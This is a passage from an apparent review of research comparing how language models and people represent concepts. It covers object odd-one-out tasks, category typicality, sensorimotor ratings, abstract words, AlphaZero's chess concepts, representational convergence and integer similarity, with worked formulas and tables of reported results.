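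People can also know about a similarity without treating it as important. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Marjieh and colleagues' prompts asked about colours directly, so a model could score well on them without giving colour any weight when it compares whole objects.

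## Everyday concepts: objects, bodily features and abstract words

Everyday objects differ in many more respects than colours do. A banana resembles a lemon in colour, a boomerang in shape and a bread roll in that both are food. Deciding which it resembles most means treating some of these respects as more important than others. Comparisons of objects therefore test which facts a model gives weight to, as well as which facts it has learned.

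Objects also make the rival explanation more plausible, because bananas and lemons have much in common no matter who compares them. We can learn more from judgments that depend on human senses, as with colour, or on human interests, as with what is dangerous, disgusting or valuable.

### Odd-one-out choices for 1,854 objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the odd-one-out task with THINGS, a database of 1,854 common objects. Each model made about 4.7 million choices, on the same triplets that 12,340 people had judged for an earlier study. These were only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. The people had judged photographs, and Gemini Pro Vision, a Google model that accepts images, also received photographs, but GPT-3.5 received only each object's name and a short definition.

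To find the properties behind the choices, the researchers gave every object a score of zero or more on each of 66 dimensions, and a program adjusted the scores until they predicted the choices as well as possible. In this method, the similarity of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their scores, so it is high when both objects score highly on the same dimensions. If s(ij) is the similarity of objects i and j, the probability of keeping i and j together and rejecting k is

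P = e^s(ij) / (e^s(ij) + e^s(ik) + e^s(jk))

Suppose lemon and banana have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to hammer. The formula then gives hammer a 79% chance of being the odd one out. The program outputs the dimensions without labels. The researchers looked at the objects that scored highest on each dimension and gave it a name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

The dimensions predicted new choices by the same model, or by people, fairly well. Accuracy was 56.7% for GPT-3.5, 63.4% for Gemini and 64.1% for people, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Neither models nor people answer these questions with perfect consistency, so the highest accuracy any method could have reached was between 65% and 74%. These figures show that the choices followed a pattern, but they don't show whether the models' pattern matched the human one.

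Du and colleagues compared the models' dimensions with the human ones. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. The dimensions could also be used to sort objects into ordinary categories. When the researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories had the closest average, they got 83.4% right with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with the human ones.

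The models lacked several dimensions that people used, including white, red, black, tubular and spherical. They also had some that people lacked, such as vegetables, livestock, headwear and frozen treats. These extra dimensions still reflect human interests, since headwear and frozen treats are natural groups only because people wear hats and eat ice cream. The human dimensions, reprinted in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), also include many based on such interests, including valuable things, weapons and dangers, and things that are stereotypically feminine. GPT-3.5 and Gemini seem to have learned groupings based on human interests more readily than those based on human vision.

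The experiment exaggerates the difference for GPT-3.5, which read definitions while people saw photographs. A photograph of a fire extinguisher shows that it is red, but a definition may not mention the colour. People might also pay less attention to colour if they had only the words. Du and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's choices became more human-like when the prompt described the particular photographs. But the lack of photographs can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini saw them and still had no dimension for red or black, although it had dimensions for shape and for crowded or stacked arrangements.

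People also took more dimensions into account for each object than the models did. The researchers dropped the least important dimensions one at a time and checked how well the rest explained the choices. To keep 95–99% of the full set's performance, they needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, but only 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

### Concepts in a base model

Both of those models had gone through post-training, so human feedback could have made their choices more human-like. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this problem by using only base models, mainly a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. In their reverse dictionary task, the prompt gave one or more descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite",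 for which the model had to supply the word. The model produced exactly the intended word 79.5% of the time with one example in the prompt, and about 89.5% of the time with 24.

A model could do this by matching each description to a stored word. To test whether it did only this, the researchers put a description in the prompt with a false label, such as a random string, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. The researchers conclude that the model works out a concept partly from its relations to others. The extra examples may also simply have shown that the answers should be English words.

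They then used the model's internal representation of each description to predict human judgments. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity rather than association, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.46 for the older fastText method. Many simple methods do badly on this test because they treat words that occur together, such as "coffee" and "cup", as similar.

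On the THINGS triplets, the base model's representations matched people's odd-one-out choices 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for fastText and a ceiling of 67.7% set by disagreement among people. On a scale where guessing is 0 and the ceiling is 100, the base model scored 56 and fastText 30. The base model did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture. This agrees with Du and colleagues' result, and with the evidence that people born blind know less about animals' colours than about their shapes.

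The model did better on graded features, such as how fast or large each animal is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested 52 category-feature pairs and found a median correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, or 0.87 after allowing for noise in the human data. The correlation was weakest for the age associated with items of clothing. Since these models had only learned to predict text, agreement on everyday objects does not require post-training, though post-training may increase or reduce it. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) investigates which model characteristics predict agreement, using 77 models.

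### Robins, penguins and the cost of a category

Robins and penguins are both birds, but people consider a robin a much better example. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tested whether models recover both which items belong to a category and this difference in *typicality* among them. It compared more than 40 models with classic human data from the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, fruit and birds.

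To compare category boundaries, they grouped the models' embeddings with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Every model beat chance, and the average at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe, which are older still and give each word a fixed embedding, came close to modern models. The rough boundaries of everyday categories must therefore be easy to recover from which words occur together.

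The models did less well on typicality. The researchers measured how close the embedding of "robin" was to that of "bird", did the same for every other item and category name, and compared the resulting ranking with human typicality ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the kind now used to generate text. The layers that separated categories best were worse at typicality. Typicality also matters for the projection claim, because a learner that treats a penguin as just as good an example of a bird as a robin has less reason to hesitate before concluding from penguins that birds in general swim.

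Shani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of compression. The word "bird" saves effort by covering thousands of species, but grouping unlike things together loses detail. They measure the total cost of a way of grouping items as

L = complexity + β × distortion

where β sets the relative weight of the two costs, and they used β = 1. For n items in groups of size m,

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ m log₂ m

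This is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. It is zero if all n items are in one group and log₂ n if each item is in its own group. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group, so it is low when groups contain only similar things.

Suppose a model places four words on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4 and seal at 5. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but one is enough for this example.

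| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| robin, sparrow, penguin; seal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| robin, sparrow; penguin, seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The second row is the human category of birds. Its centre is at 1.67, so the squared distances are 2.78 for the robin, 0.44 for the sparrow and 5.44 for the penguin. The seal adds nothing because it is alone in its group. The average over the four animals is 2.17, and the penguin contributes well over half of it. Moving the penguin into a group with the seal cuts the cost from 2.98 to 1.25. By this measure the human category is inefficient, even though penguins have feathers, lay eggs and share their ancestry with robins.

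In the real data, the clusters from the models' embeddings always scored as more efficient than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people accept some inefficiency to keep distinctions that help with flexible reasoning.

This comparison favours the models' clusters. K-means searches for compact, low-distortion groups in the embedding space, whereas the human categories did not come from such a search. One would therefore expect the clusters to score better even if a model's similarity structure were very human. There is also no evidence that a model uses these clusters. In the example, a separate program grouped the penguin with the seal, and the model might still call the penguin a bird every time.

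The typicality result is not open to this objection, but it depends on the distance between words such as "robin" and "bird", and typicality could show up elsewhere in a model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues recovered fine differences between animals from a base model by looking for particular features. A model's answers may also be more human-like than its embeddings. Du and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-VL, a small model that accepts images. Its internal similarities for 48 objects correlated with people's at 0.42, while the correlation for its odd-one-out choices was 0.70. Shani and colleagues worked only with embeddings, so a model that did badly in their test might still rate robins as more typical birds than penguins if asked.

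### Whether the structure depends on the task

If a model's embeddings and answers give different results, it is unclear which shows its similarity structure, or whether it has a single one. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, raised this problem in a study of GPT-3. They measured similarity among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in three ways. In one task, some participants listed features and others checked which items had them. In another, participants chose which of two items was more like a third. In the last, they rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other data from people in the United States.

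The researchers turned each set of results into a map and measured how much of the variation in one map's distances another map accounted for. For people, the figure was 96% between features and choices, 84% between features and ratings, and 72% between choices and ratings. The table shows the share of variation in the human maps that GPT-3's maps accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human choices | Human ratings |
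|---|---|---|---|
| features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its own features and choices. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a common conceptual core guides people's behaviour in every task, while a model may organise its concepts differently whenever the instructions change.

Most of the inconsistency in the table came from the task that used a numerical scale, so another possible explanation is that GPT-3 was simply bad at using one. Its features and choices accounted for 72% of each other's variation, well below the human 96% for the same two tasks but no lower than the weakest match between human tasks. These items also make high figures easy to reach, because separating tools from reptiles already accounts for much of the variation. Within each of the two groups, the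 arrangement based on GPT-3's choices was quite unlike the human one.

Later models handle scales much better, as GPT-4's ratings of colours and tones show. There is also evidence that a model's similarities are stable within a single task. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' study, the base model's similarity matrix with 24 examples in the prompt correlated at 0.97 with its matrix for 120 examples, and the correlation was 0.80 even with one example. The method of measurement still makes a large difference, though. Du and colleagues found that the internal similarities of a small Llama 3.1 model correlated at only 0.55 with those implied by its choices, and those of Qwen2-VL at 0.38. Neither study repeats the three-task test, but together they suggest that newer models have a fairly stable structure for any one task, and that no single measurement captures all of it.

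### Smell, touch and movement

Researchers can also study concepts by asking people how strongly they experience each one through each sense or part of the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with human ratings. Six of the 18 rating scales covered the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with the legs, arms, torso, mouth and rest of the head. The other seven did not ask directly about the senses or movement. They included *valence* (how good or bad something seems) and *arousal* (how exciting or calming it is).

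The models received almost the same instructions as people. When the researchers asked how much the model experienced a word through a sense or action, it replied that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. The test therefore measures knowledge about human experience.

The table gives rank correlations with people's average ratings. Some of the figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

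| Scale | Type | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| valence | non-sensory | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| concreteness | non-sensory | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| arousal | non-sensory | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| vision | sensory | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| legs and feet | motor | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People disagree more about some scales than others, so Xu, Peng and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. Across four models, agreement matched the human level in 16 of 28 tests on non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on sensory scales and 2 of 20 on motor scales.

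All six successes on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4, which also matched people on every non-sensory scale. It fell slightly short on smell and on movements of the legs, mouth and torso, and further short on hearing. The general conclusion that models do well on non-sensory features, worse on sensory ones and worst on motor ones therefore describes the other three models better than it describes GPT-4.

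The order also varies when all the ratings in a domain are combined into a similarity matrix. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensory features, and about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was 0.21 to 0.24 lower for both, and the senses and movement did not differ significantly.

The human data for movement may also be noisier. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected similar ratings for 112 ambiguous words in sentences, so people rated "table" separately in "wooden table" and "data table". On average, one person's ratings correlated with those of the rest of the group at about 0.64 for the senses but only 0.47 to 0.50 for actions. GPT-4's ratings of the words in context agreed reasonably well with people's. Ratings of single words seem to reflect mainly a word's most common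 meaning, so a model that rates a different meaning would score lower for that reason alone.

### What images add

Unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text. If images helped, their gains over the text-only models should be largest on scales closely tied to vision. Xu, Peng and colleagues measured this by correlating people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and close to zero for taste. It explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Touch ratings also improved, perhaps because people can learn about shape by either looking or touching.

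These models differ in more than their use of images, and two other results suggest that images matter less than this analysis implies. GPT-4 also almost closed its gap with individual people on taste, which has almost nothing to do with vision. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4 on these ratings. Marjieh and colleagues' sensory ratings are consistent with these results. Images probably help, but better training on text seems able to produce much of the same gain.

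### Abstract words

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found that text-trained models do poorly with abstract words such as "justice" or "art" in an open-ended task, although one might expect them to do best with words for things that people can't see or touch. Each of 21 models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and the researchers repeated this ten times. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

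Another model then sorted every answer into one of four classes: senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, or purely verbal association. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that human sorting barely changed the results. For each word, they calculated how often the answers fell into each class and correlated these frequencies with those for people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment, with different words and classes, gave 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

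The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned feelings less often. Even where their overall frequencies were similar to people's, as with sensory answers, they often gave those answers for different words than people did. They also agreed with one another more than with people, so random variation in their answers is unlikely to have caused the low scores, since it would also have lowered their agreement with one another.

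The same models did much better in another experiment, where Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 named scales, including colour, emotion, morality and time. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and here larger models did better. Two small Gemma models also had internal features that tracked many of these scales. When the researchers strengthened a feature connected with inner states in one of these models, the share of its answers about inner states rose by 9.4 percentage points.

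So the models had much of the relevant knowledge but did not produce it as people do. Suresh and colleagues found that GPT-3's performance depended on the task in a similar way. GPT-3 was worst at rating and fairly good at listing features of tools and reptiles, while the models of 2026 rate well but list the properties of abstract words differently from people.

### Missing text or a missing body

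The weak results for the senses and movement have two main explanations. One is that people leave out what every reader already knows, such as that walking involves the legs, so it rarely appears in a model's training text. The other is that some knowledge requires a body. This idea comes from *grounded cognition*, a research programme that holds that concepts get their meaning from their connection with perception, action and feeling. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that the meaning of a concept may depend not only on the body but also on the situation or on regularities in the environment, such as gravity.

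Xu, Peng and colleagues consider both explanations for the motor results. In support of the bodily explanation, they cite evidence that damage to the brain's motor areas makes it harder for people to process action words. This is good evidence about how people understand "kick", but it doesn't show that a different kind of system would need motor areas to make the same judgments. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a more direct test, which is to compare how grounded and ungrounded systems represent concepts. If there is no measurable difference, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand.

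The two explanations also make different predictions. If models fall short because text rarely states the obvious, they should improve as they learn from more text or use it better. If a body is essential, their scores should level off well below the human level. On ratings, the evidence so far favours the first prediction. GPT-4 was close to individual people on most sensory and motor scales, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well from text alone, and ratings in the 2026 study improved with model size. The remaining gap could reflect something that text cannot supply. The two Gemma models that Chlapanis and colleagues examined most closely scored far below the human ceiling on the sensory scales, though these models were small.

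Information can be present in text and still be hard to extract. Xu, Peng and colleagues note that GPT-3 learned from the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading, while a child learns what a flower smells like by smelling one. *Language writ large* suggests that large-scale regularities in human language may explain why models seem so coherent without any contact with the things they describe. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise a problem for the contrast between learning from language and learning from the senses. If language already carries rich information about the senses, a test of "language alone" is partly a test of what models inherit, through text, from other people's sensory experience.

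A lack of relevant text does not explain the results with abstract words well. People write about their feelings constantly, and models rate the emotional tone of words almost exactly as people do. But models and people differ in which properties they mention without being asked about them. Similarly, the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit did not sort by them. Having a body might also explain the difference between models and people, because someone who has felt awe may think of it first when asked about art.

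Post-training is another possible cause. Companies train assistants to give clear and informative answers, so an assistant asked for the properties of "justice" may answer in the style of a reference book. Chlapanis and colleagues instead attribute the excess of verbal associations to next-token prediction. If they are right, base models should show this excess as strongly as the assistants built from them.

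## Systems trained without human text: how much likeness arises anyway

The rival explanation is that language models group things as people do because both have learned about the same world. We can test this on systems trained without any human text. If these systems arrive at the same groupings as people, a language model need not have inherited them from text.

Few systems have developed human-like concepts clearly without human influence. Some image classifiers have internal units that respond to things people recognise, but people supplied their training data and chose the categories. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, give this human influence as a reason to study AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero began with random weights and never saw a human game, unlike language models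 that undergo reinforcement learning after training on human text.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and an expected result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

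The researchers defined a concept as any formula that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves. They took positions from 100,000 human games, recorded the network's internal activity for each one, and fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of that activity that predicts the value of a concept. If the probe also works on new positions, the network's activity contains easily readable information about the concept.

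For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved rapidly. They also did badly on the raw board position and on an untrained network, so the information became easy to read only through training. In an earlier version of the study, McGrath and colleagues (2021) report that from 64,000 steps onwards, a probe halfway through the network explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Some concepts never became readable, including many that involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. But the probes could use only a small part of the network's activity, which may have made concepts spread over many pieces harder to read.

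A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. The network may represent something else that goes along with it, and a probe can't tell the two apart. To find out which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, the researchers predicted that evaluation from the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece:

predicted result = tanh(w₁ · pawns + w₂ · knights + w₃ · bishops + w₄ · rooks + w₅ · queens + b)

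The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights w show how much each type of piece counts, and b is a constant. Chess books traditionally value a knight or bishop at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. AlphaZero's weights, divided by the weight for a pawn, came close to these values after about 128,000 training steps. In a similar analysis with broader concepts, the total value of the pieces mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility became important mainly after 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, noticed much the same order when he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training.

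AlphaZero learned chess without human data and came to value the pieces roughly as people do. AlphaZero and people both play to win under the same rules, which make a queen more useful than a knight for any player.

The likeness had limits. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's scores for threats and for the value of the pieces became harder to read from the later layers. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or may have come to assess threats differently from Stockfish. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another grandmaster-level chess network. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

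AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from human ones. Nearly every recorded game before 1800 began with pawn to e4, and players have since widened their choice. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. By the end of training, its first moves were about as varied as a choice among seven equally likely moves, compared with fewer than four for top players in the late twentieth century. Part of this difference comes from random variation added during training to encourage exploration.

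In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Players long considered one of them, the Berlin defence, slightly worse, but many experts now rate the two as equal. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other move nearly as much. When the game doesn't favour either option, a learner can acquire a strong preference by chance. Buckner suggested that this may also have happened with human practice and the word "green".

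### Chess concepts that people lacked

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse line that it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that satisfied

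v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t, where z⁺ is the network's internal activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along the rejected one. Such a list represents something that the chosen line has more of than the rejected line. For plans meant to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the candidate concepts found this way were of little use, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept only the concepts that could be taught, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they kept only those that could be rebuilt more accurately from the patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed another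 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

This measure of novelty may be somewhat biased. The network had learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it might represent those games in more detail than human ones even if they contained no new ideas. But four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, also found the ideas unfamiliar. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster described part of AlphaZero's plan as "not natural".

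To see whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
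|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. This is a test of projection, but the numbers are small, and some of the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas, but a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have been a better check.

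Schut and colleagues speculate that people approach a position with fixed expectations about which concepts are relevant, whereas AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Unlike AlphaZero, people also play against opponents who get tired and run short of time. If so, some human chess concepts are natural only for players with human limits, even though the rules are the same for everyone.

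### Do vision and language models converge?

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it leaves less room for different concepts than everyday life does. For everyday objects, the closest available control is a vision model trained without captions or labels. It may learn by filling in hidden parts of photographs, or by giving similar embeddings to two crops of the same photograph. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report that visual representations learned without language now match those learned with it.

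*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable AI models of all kinds are converging on the same way of representing the world. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog on a beach" both come from the same scene, so a model that handles either kind of data well has to keep track of dogs, beaches and how often they occur together. The more tasks a model has to do well, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them, so better models should have less room to differ.

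Huh and colleagues tested this with photographs and their captions. The vision model received only the photographs and the language model only the captions. For each photograph, they found the ten others with the most similar embeddings in the vision model, and for its caption the ten nearest captions in the language model. The score for that pair is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

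score = (number of shared neighbours) / 10

If three of the ten match, the pair scores 0.3, and the overall score is the average over all pairs. With the 1,024 pairs in the sample, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Agreement between vision and language models rose as the language models got better at predicting text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how high the scores came out when the items were paired at random between models. After the correction, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared for measures that compare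 the overall arrangement of the embeddings, but it remained for measures based on nearest neighbours. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues from this contrast that models converge on relations between items more than on exact distances.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link with language ability became much weaker when the researchers increased the sample to about a million items. In a sample of a thousand photographs, a beagle's nearest neighbours may be dogs of any breed, so both models need only recognise dogs to agree. A sample of a million contains many beagles, so agreement requires much finer distinctions. The original result could therefore reflect agreement on broad categories, which even very old language methods can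 recover by tracking which words occur together.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They found that the trend continues in newer language models when the captions are clean and informative, although agreement between a vision model and a language model was still well below that between two models of the same kind.

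*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares models by how their internal activity affects their output, not just by their embeddings. For each word, the researchers calculated the change in activity that would most increase a model's tendency to produce that word. These changes are vectors, and the sets from vision and language models matched approximately after a single rotation. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so a perfect match would mean an identical similarity structure. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text, that model named a different object there. This is good evidence that the match affects behaviour, but poor evidence about learning without people, because the model that named the object had learned from language, and image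 classifiers learn from labels that people chose.

### Photographs are human data too

Even a vision model trained without captions or labels has learned from people indirectly, because people took the photographs. Photographers choose subjects that interest them, usually put the main one near the middle, and shoot from about head height. Colour cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes. A camera built for bees would also need to record ultraviolet. If a vision model groups colours as people do, the camera may be the reason.

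Captions involve a further human selection, since the writer mentions the dog and the beach but leaves out the angle of the shadows. Agreement between a vision model and a language model may therefore reflect what people notice as well as how the world is arranged. Herbst and colleagues' finding about informative captions fits either interpretation.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about, because the same internal state may correlate equally well with several things. Two models that respond alike to a set of photographs could both be tracking tigers, tiger-like appearances, or the kind of scene in which people photograph tigers. The match alone does not show that the models have converged on reality.

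Evidence from people suggests that language preserves much of the similarity structure of what they see. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs by similarity, and to do the same with the captions in a separate session. Averaged across people, the two arrangements had a rank correlation of 0.78. For individuals it was only 0.16, so the agreement is mostly in what the group has in common.

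Simkova and colleagues also compared two sets of image networks that differed only in what they had learned to predict. Networks trained to predict a language model's embeddings of the captions matched people's arrangements better than networks trained to predict category labels. The advantage held for both photographs and captions. This suggests that text contributes something human-like that pictures and labels do not. But a caption's embedding contains far more information than a label, so any richer training target might have helped. A comparison with networks trained on photographs alone would show more directly what language adds.

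### A test for convergence and inheritance

These results suggest that we can judge any likeness between a model and people by asking what the grouping depends on. The likeness fits convergence if the grouping depends on features of the world or the task that any successful learner would have to deal with, but inheritance is the better explanation if it depends on human bodies or culture. Imagining a learner with the same task but different senses and a different history can help distinguish these cases, though finding a real one is better.

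Suppose a language model treats a rook as worth more than a bishop. A rook can reach any square on an empty board, while a bishop can reach only half of them, which makes the rook more useful for winning. AlphaZero arrived at roughly the human piece values without human games, so convergence is enough to explain the likeness, although the language model may still have learned the values from a chess book.

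BERT, a text-only model, placed violet closer to orange than to aqua. Human colour vision explains this grouping and wavelength does not, so the model most likely inherited it from people who could see it. A vision model that made the same grouping would not be evidence against this, because its photographs came from cameras designed for human eyes.

Many groupings depend partly on the things grouped and partly on facts about people. Bread and bananas count as food because of their chemistry and because humans can digest them. A system can also know about a human grouping without sharing it, just as an alien scientist who had studied people could report that they find violet reddish without seeing it that way. The test is therefore more informative for tasks that don't mention people, such as odd-one-out choices, than for questions about what people perceive.

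## Integers: likeness of digits mixed with likeness of quantity

The numbers 331 and 231 look alike because they differ in only one digit, but 331 is much closer in value to 357. The likeness of digits depends on how people write numbers. In base 4, 331 becomes 11023 and 231 becomes 3213, and most of the resemblance disappears. Closeness in value does not depend on people, so researchers can use integers to separate it from a likeness that comes from human convention.

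### Two distances between numbers

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. *Logarithmic numerical distance* reflects the fact that people distinguish large quantities less finely than small ones, so that 10 and 20 seem further apart than 500 and 510. One version is

d(x, y) = 1 − e^(−|log x − log y|)

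For positive numbers, this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The distance is 0.5 between 10 and 20 but only 0.02 between 500 and 510. The two measures disagree about which number is closer to 331:

| Compared with 331 | Edit distance | Difference in value | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 1 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 357 | 2 | 26 | 0.07 |

### Ratings for every pair up to 999

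In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues used both distances to analyse similarity ratings from six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model rated the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked only how similar "the two numbers" were.

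On average, the two distances together explained 72.6% of the variation in a model's ratings. The researchers then repeated the task with labels from programming, where int(331) stands for a quantity and str(331) for a string of characters.

| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| no label | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

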